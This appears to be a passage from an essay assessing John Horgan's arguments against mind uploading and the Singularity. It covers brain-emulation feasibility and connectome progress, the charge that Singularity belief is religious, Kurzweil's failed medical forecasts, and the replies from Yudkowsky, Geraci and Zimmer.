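| Every molecule (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10⁴³ | 96 |

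Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that each tenfold increase in the computing power required adds about five years. If Rose's extra processing made the brain 1,000 times more powerful than Horgan's figure, it would delay uploading by only about 15 years. They projected that a $1 million computer would reach the electrical level between 2033 and 2068, depending on how fast prices fell.

But prices can't fall forever. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 study that expected heat to become the main problem for massively parallel computers at somewhere between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations per second. The top of that range is 100,000 times Horgan's figure of 10¹⁶, which leaves room for Rose to be right that the figure is too low. If it is too low by a factor of a million or more, uploading will probably need a different kind of hardware, not just cheaper chips of the present kind.

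### Copying without understanding

Horgan assumes that nobody can copy a mind without knowing the neural code. Sandberg and Bostrom disagree. They define whole brain emulation as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model of it faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. They argue that this requires a complete list of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbors, but not an understanding of why the whole arrangement produces a thought.

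Crick and Koch thought 40-hertz oscillations were important for consciousness. If these oscillations arise from the way neurons respond to one another, an accurate model of the neurons will oscillate too, even if the programmers have never heard of the theory. The same goes for rate codes, temporal codes and any code that nobody has thought of yet.

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in the same issue of *IEEE Spectrum* as Horgan. In *Economics of the Singularity*, he proposed copying the brain without trying to understand the mind. Horgan later asked him, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, why engineers should be able to emulate brains if scientists can't explain them. Hanson answered that engineers would only have to understand how each type of cell processes signals. He compared this to running old programs on a new computer, which people already do by making the new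 machine imitate the old one, without knowing how the programs work.

Moravec's imagined surgeon also relies on local models, one for each layer of tissue. The procedure assumes a comprehensive understanding of the tissue, but that could just mean knowing how the cells are arranged and how each kind responds. The surgeon doesn't have to know which pulses represent a memory of the patient's mother.

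The neural code is even less of an obstacle to Moravec's robots. In Horgan's 2008 article, Minsky conceded that computers couldn't tell cats from dogs without painstaking programming. About five years later neural networks were doing it well after training on labeled photographs, and nobody had cracked the neural code in the meantime. In the same issue, Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, proposed showing a machine a film still of a liquor-store robbery and asking what was going on. No machine came close to managing this in 2008, but chatbots now describe such pictures routinely. (Koch and Tononi meant it as a test of consciousness, which is another matter.)

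Horgan's argument works better against another idea he discusses, brain chips that would load knowledge or skills directly into a person's head. Such a chip would have to write new information in a form the rest of the brain could use. Andrew Schwartz of the University of Pittsburgh had trained monkeys to control robotic arms through chips in the motor cortex, but he told Horgan that no one knew how brains encode memories.

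### Knowing what to copy

Sandberg and Bostrom admit that engineers need to understand the brain well enough to know which details matter in emulating it. Similarly, a medieval monk could copy a Greek manuscript without knowing Greek, but he had to be able to tell the letters from the stains.

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan depends on what they call scale separation, meaning that large-scale behavior doesn't depend on every small-scale detail. Physicists can predict how a laser's light builds up without following each atom, but nobody can predict the large-scale motion of turbulent water without simulating the small eddies as well. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains have scale separation at some level of detail between the atom and the whole organ. If there is no such level, they write, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

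Hanson's comparison with old computer programs makes this look easier than it is. Engineers design computers so that the logic doesn't depend on small variations in the current. Brains evolved, and nothing required evolution to separate their computation so neatly from their physical details. Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, went further and saw no reason to think anyone would ever scan a brain and produce a working copy in software. That is too strong, since nothing in physics obviously rules it out, but nobody has shown which details of a brain a copy could leave out. If Rose is right that genes and hormones do some of the computing, a model made only of neurons and synapses would omit part of the mind.

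Rose also asked Horgan to imagine a "cerebroscope," a device that records everything happening in a brain in real time, from molecules to whole regions. If it recorded Rose's brain while he watched a red bus come down the street, Rose thought scientists could not work out from the recording what he was feeling. A bus had nearly run him over when he was a child, and his reaction to buses grew out of that and everything else in his life. To interpret the recording, scientists would need his "entire neural and hormonal life history," along with the experiences that went with it. They would even need to know about the society he lived in, since a recent terrorist attack on a bus would change how he felt about buses.

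Horgan concludes that an individual psyche is too complicated to extract and move to another medium. But this doesn't follow from the story of the bus. Rose shows that a brain would be very hard to *interpret*, but uploading requires only a copy. The childhood accident can affect Rose today only if it left a physical trace in him. A sufficiently complete copy would contain that trace, and would presumably be nervous around buses too, even if none of the scientists knew why.

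Edelman told Horgan that a brain never responds to the same input with the same set of signals twice. This objection has a similar answer, since the original brain can't repeat itself exactly either. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done.

Personal history makes copying a mind harder in practice, because a scan of an average brain won't do and the traces of that history could be almost anywhere: in the strength of synapses, in the proteins inside cells, or outside the brain altogether. A 2008 Econlib post objected to Hanson that an emulator couldn't direct the post author's body to catch a baseball, because it hadn't lived in that body while he was learning. A good scan should capture the skill if it is stored in the brain, but the copy may have to practice if part of the skill depends on the particular muscles and nerves.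 Sandberg and Bostrom expected that newly started emulations might need time to adjust to their bodies.

### From worms to mice

Koch and Tononi thought that people would eventually build conscious machines, but not by copying brains in the next few decades. They gave the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. In 1986 scientists published its connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons, including about 6,000 chemical synapses. More than twenty years later, scientists still had no working model of how its nervous system functions.

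Sandberg and Bostrom were more hopeful that year. They saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately, and judged that computers could already handle the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies. By 2025 this optimism looked premature. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe models of the worm that reproduce particular behaviors, but still treat a validated emulation of a small animal as a future goal. Progress may have been slow partly because, by their estimate, fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

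The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At that price, mapping the 100 billion neurons Horgan counts in a human brain would still cost $10 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. It contains 166,700 neurons, and a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many.

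Scientists have mapped only pieces of the mouse brain. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, and also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. Having both is rare, and it is valuable because a connectome shows which neurons connect but omits much of what determines how they behave. Most maps lack information about the chemicals a neuron releases, the receptors at its synapses and the channels in its membrane. Zanichelli and colleagues say that working out function from structure is still an unsolved challenge. Recordings could fill some of the gaps, but nobody has yet recorded every spike from even 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

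This supports Horgan's objection better than his argument about the code did. Simulations with very simplified neurons have approached the scale of a human brain on large computer clusters, so computing power is no longer the main difficulty. Researchers lack the data to make the neurons behave correctly, and they don't yet know which data they need. For example, they don't know whether glial cells, which support neurons, or the chemicals that adjust whole circuits are essential.

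The best-known recent demonstration has a gap of this kind. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems used a model of a fruit fly's brain to control a simulated body, and the fly walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the model had 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. But the connections never change with experience, so the fly can't form memories, which is a serious omission for someone hoping to survive in a computer.

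Lifelike behavior is also poor evidence that a copy is faithful. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (August 2026) connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. They then trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked very realistically, even though a worm has no legs. The researchers call the result "biologically meaningless" and warn against judging a brain model by how its body moves.

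People could make the same mistake about a copied mind. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, from a simulation, which only has to match the outputs. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. A chatbot trained on Rose's diary might write very well about buses without containing his memory of the bus that nearly hit him.

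The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project to train a model of the human brain on data scientists plan to collect over five years. It is still unclear whether the project is feasible and what it would be useful for. A model that learned to predict brain recordings could be useful to medicine and still be a simulation in this sense.

Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to start with worms, fish and flies, collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals and testing which details a faithful model needs. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether a human copy would need 10¹⁸ operations per second or 10²⁵, or what a scanner would have to detect.

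## Horgan's charge that the Singularity is a religion, and the replies

Horgan ended *The consciousness conundrum* by explaining why clever people expected to upload their minds when the science was so far behind. "The singularity is a religious rather than a scientific vision," he wrote. The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) picked out this passage as his main conclusion. He borrowed a joke from the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod, who had called the Singularity "the rapture for nerds," after the belief that Jesus will carry the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Horgan was sympathetic at this stage, and had opened the article by saying that he was 54, with gray hair and a bad knee, and would love to believe in the Singularity.

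The sympathy didn't last. In *Science Cult*, a *Newsweek* essay, Horgan (2009) called the movement "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science." His 2010 *Scientific American* column, *Singularity Schtick*, described the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he had debated Kurzweil, as "a revival meeting for the faithful." He wondered whether Kurzweil still believed any of it or was just selling books, lectures and health supplements. Horgan later titled an essay on his website *The Singularity Cult*.

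By then Horgan's main target was Kurzweil, and some of the criticism doesn't fit Moravec, who built robots instead of promoting immortality. But Moravec wanted to take part in the future he predicted. Wood's report from the summit, *The Singularity will go mainstream* (2008), quotes Vinge repeating Moravec's remark, "I intend to ride the curve."

In calling the Singularity a religion, Horgan claims that its believers are motivated by fear of death, that their belief resembles a prophecy of the end times, and that it is false. The Singularity could still happen even if he is right about their motive and the form of their belief.

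### Fear of death

Kurzweil is open about wanting to live for hundreds of years and hoping to bring back his dead father. *Will machines outsmart man?* (Grossman, 2008) reported that Kurzweil was taking 250 vitamins and other supplements a day. *I Robot*, a 2009 profile, quoted a scientist due to teach at his Singularity University as saying that Kurzweil was having "the single most public midlife crisis that any male has ever gone through."

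Critics also found the forecast dates suspicious. *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special issue, complained that believers always predicted the breakthrough just soon enough to save themselves. Grossman made a similar point by giving the forecasters' ages. Vinge was 64 and expected the Singularity by 2030, when he would have been about 86; he died in 2024. Kurzweil was 60 and expected it in 2045, when he would be 97, so the date was convenient only if his supplements worked as he hoped. Moravec will be about 80 in 2028 and in his early nineties in 2040. His first forecast, from the mid-1970s, would have come true before he was 40.

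Horgan put his charge to Eliezer Yudkowsky in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects machines to surpass people. Horgan said he had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, and asked why that was wrong. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky answered. "This never works." He argued that some people will be escapist whatever the facts of computer science are, so their escapism is very little evidence about those facts. Even if it is childish to believe there are goblins in the closet, he said, the way to find out is to look.

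Yudkowsky is right about this. Nearly everybody, including Horgan, would like not to die, and that wish would be just as common whether or not uploading was possible. But a strong wish does make people more likely to misjudge the evidence, and one can check whether they have.

Kurzweil does poorly on this check because his forecasts failed on medicine, the subject that mattered most to his own survival. In *Can You Live Forever?*, the science journalist Carl Zimmer compares his forecasts about computers with those about medicine. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1998, and he was right with a year to spare. In 1999 he predicted that bioengineered treatments would greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009, and they did not. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he also said in 2009 that technology would be able to return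 him to a biological age of 40 by 2024.

Kurzweil's health advice follows the same pattern. He recommended 500 milligrams of vitamin C a day, citing a small study of precancerous cells in dishes as evidence that it helps against cancer. Zimmer points to a trial in which researchers followed 7,627 women for about ten years, half taking that dose and half a placebo, and found no overall benefit against cancer. Zimmer offers another explanation for the failed medical forecasts, that understanding grows more slowly than computing power, but this doesn't explain why anyone would prefer the cell study to the trial.

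Wishful thinking could have affected Moravec's calculation less, because even a large error in his estimate of the brain's computing power moves the predicted date by only a few years. If hope affected his forecast, it was probably in his assumption that the software would soon follow the hardware, or in his confidence that a copied pattern would still be him.

### The form of a prophecy

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the comparison with religion much more carefully than Horgan did, and treats Moravec as its central figure. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In those writings, good people suffer in a corrupt world, God is about to overthrow it, and the faithful will live forever in a new kingdom in glorified bodies.

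Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, set out the modern version in four parts:

1. The world divides into mind and body, with the mind as the valuable part.
2. People are unhappy in their bodies because brains learn slowly and then die.
3. A glorious new world of computation is coming, which Moravec calls the "Mind Fire."
4. People will join it by uploading themselves into machines.

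They even see a parallel to Jesus's thousand-year reign on Earth, since Moravec expected robots to give people a comfortable life here before biological life ended.

Much of Horgan's charge fits Moravec, who titled one essay *Dualism Through Reductionism* and thought of the body as mere jelly. In *Mind Children* he wrote that the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" was the worst aspect of a person's death. He also suggested that future minds could bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail, an idea that closely resembles resurrection.

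Other parts of the comparison with religion fit badly. Nobody judges the living and the dead in Moravec's future, and people who never believed in it can be uploaded as easily as those who did. Moravec also said what result would prove him wrong, which ancient prophets did not usually do.

Geraci wants to know how predictions that resemble religion affect what the public expects and what governments fund. He says these effects matter whether or not the predictions are accurate, and he doesn't claim that the resemblance makes them false. He also uses a very broad definition of religion, taken from the historian David Chidester, who describes it as "the negotiation of what it means to be human" in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. By that definition, Horgan's own view that science exists to tell people what they are and where they are going could also be considered somewhat religious.

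A technology can fulfill a religious hope and still work. In the Gospels, Jesus gives sight to the blind, and in 2017 American regulators approved a gene therapy that improves vision in people with one kind of inherited blindness. It would be odd to doubt the therapy because it resembles one of his miracles.

The philosopher John Messerly (2016) makes a related reply to Horgan in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* He writes that people sometimes long for things that turn out to be true, and that Horgan discredits technological immortality by associating it with religious immortality. Messerly thinks that religious immortality has no evidence behind it, while technological immortality rests on scientific possibilities. This is a fair answer to the word "pseudoscientific," but a limited one, because many things are scientifically possible and Horgan was objecting to people who expected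 technological immortality within a few decades.

The story's religious form is a reason to examine its parts separately. Yudkowsky told Horgan about an experiment at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group of experts estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that diplomatic relations with the Soviets would break down completely. Another group estimated the chance of the breakdown alone and gave a lower probability, although two events can't be more likely together than either is by itself. The extra detail had made the story more convincing. Superhuman machines, uploading, eternal life and the return of the dead fit together naturally in a story about the end of the world, but each forecast needs its own evidence. The evidence for superhuman machines is far better than the evidence for the rest.

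### The debate with Kurzweil

Most of *Science Cult* is about facts, despite its last line. Horgan repeated his arguments about common sense and the neural code, then turned to medicine. He wrote that researchers had run hundreds of gene therapy trials without one unqualified success, so it was "absurd" to say that immortality was close.

Horgan had made much the same case to Kurzweil in person at the 2008 summit, where he listed fusion, infectious disease, cancer, gene therapy and mental illness as fields in which progress had been flat. He also said that the believers' religious language could damage the standing of science when it badly needed public support. Wood, who was in the audience, reports that Kurzweil agreed that not every technology improves exponentially. Kurzweil claimed that a field begins to do so when it becomes an information science, and that medicine was becoming one.

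At the following year's summit, Zimmer saw a good reason to doubt this. Scientists had sequenced the complete genomes of 4,087 flu viruses, and the cost per virus had fallen to a few hundred dollars. Yet swine flu was spreading through New York at the time, and New Yorkers could only wash their hands and wait for a vaccine.

Kurzweil's answer looks better now than it did then. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published, and in 2023 American regulators approved two gene therapies for sickle-cell disease. Horgan was wrong if he thought that gene therapy would not advance. But the Covid vaccine still took most of a year to test, because people's bodies respond no faster than they used to, and none of these treatments stops aging.

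Horgan also asked Kurzweil at the summit whether the neural code behind human reasoning would run on something other than a brain. According to Grossman, Kurzweil replied that the key to the Singularity was amplifying intelligence, and that a machine with emotional intelligence that passed the Turing test would convince people it was conscious, though he admitted that this would not be philosophical proof. That is a reasonable answer about machines, but it doesn't address whether Kurzweil himself would survive being uploaded to one.

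### Fifty million bytes

In *Singularity Schtick*, Horgan discussed one of Kurzweil's arguments in detail. Kurzweil had written that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it appears, because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. He called this "a level of complexity we can handle."

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and since there are four kinds of letter, each takes two bits to record:

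3 billion letters × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 750 million bytes

Kurzweil got down to 50 million bytes by assuming that much of the genome is repetition, but his argument would work nearly as well without that much compression. If the brain is 100 million times simpler than it looks, its apparent complexity is 5 quadrillion bytes, or about five bytes for each of the quadrillion synapses in Horgan's 2008 article. The genome is far too small to list all those connections, so it must contain rules by which a brain grows and then learns.

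Horgan replied that neuroscience and genetics had spent the past decade or two finding deeper levels of complexity. He cited reports in *The New York Times* that the genome project had so far produced little for medicine, and that geneticists looking for the roots of common diseases were almost back where they had started. Zimmer writes that scientists had expected about 100,000 protein-coding genes but found only about 20,000, along with tens of thousands of other genes whose jobs they were just beginning to work out.

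These discoveries don't make the genome any longer, so they don't refute Kurzweil's figure, but they do count against his conclusion that people can handle that much information. Short instructions can be very hard to understand if their result depends on the conditions in which they are carried out, and a genome does nothing without a living cell to read it. To get from the 50 million bytes to a working brain, engineers would have to know how proteins fold and interact, how cells divide and move, and what a child learns afterward, so Horgan had the stronger argument on this question.

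The figure also has almost no bearing on uploading. Identical twins have nearly the same genome but different memories, and memories are what a person would most want to keep. Kurzweil's idea has done well in artificial intelligence. The program that trains a large language model is tiny compared with the trained network, so a short design can produce something enormously complicated by learning. But nobody got that design from DNA, and Moravec's forecast didn't depend on the genome.

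### A distraction from real problems

Horgan also complained on moral grounds that dreams of the Singularity drew attention away from problems that scientists and engineers should be working on. At the end of the 2008 article he listed nuclear proliferation, poverty, famine, climate change and AIDS among them.

Kurzweil believed that the same exponential trends would solve such problems. The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* summarizes his claim that solar power was doubling every year and was eight doublings, or about ten years, from meeting nearly all the world's energy needs. Solar power grew enormously, but in 2024 it supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity. Anyone who worried less about the climate because of that forecast would have been mistaken, which is the kind of harm Horgan had in mind.

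Yudkowsky acknowledged to Horgan that if machines never improve themselves to superhuman levels, the money spent on his institute should have bought mosquito nets. But if they do and nobody has learned to control them, he said, the children saved by the nets will die anyway. He thought the second outcome more likely. That prediction is debatable, but it's hard to call it escapism. Horgan also admitted that he had once mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

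The complaint about distraction therefore depends on the forecast being wrong, or at least very premature, so it can't be used as evidence against the forecast. Horgan also offered little evidence that many engineers had been distracted. When Geraci visited Moravec's old institute at Carnegie Mellon, many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Geraci did find some influence in Washington, where Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favor of a nanotechnology bill. Spending on nanotechnology later doubled, but that is very different from funding the pursuit of eternal life.

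### What Zimmer found

Zimmer admired *Science Cult*, which he called "devastating," and went to the 2009 summit in New York as a skeptic. Afterward he visited and telephoned scientists working on the technologies Kurzweil was counting on. None of them took Kurzweil's vision of the future seriously. Olaf Sporns, a neuroscientist at Indiana University who had built a computer model of the connections among 1,000 regions of the brain, said of uploading, "This is not going to happen." He expected brain simulations to improve but thought it ridiculous to suppose they would capture an individual's mind.

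Sporns was just as confident that robots would one day think much as people do. The psychologist Gary Marcus didn't believe a speaker who promised humanlike AI within ten years, but he told Zimmer that "there are going to be machines that are cleverer than we are" and that people should start preparing for them. Zimmer said afterward that he had not drunk the Kool-Aid but had "taken a sip."

*IEEE Spectrum*'s editors had reached a similar position the year before. They mocked the hope of escaping death by computer but thought a conscious machine would eventually be built. So the people who examined the question mostly agreed with Horgan about immortality and disagreed with him about machines. By calling the whole Singularity a religion, he made it easy to dismiss both ideas together. Moravec had at least distinguished them by setting a date only for the machines.
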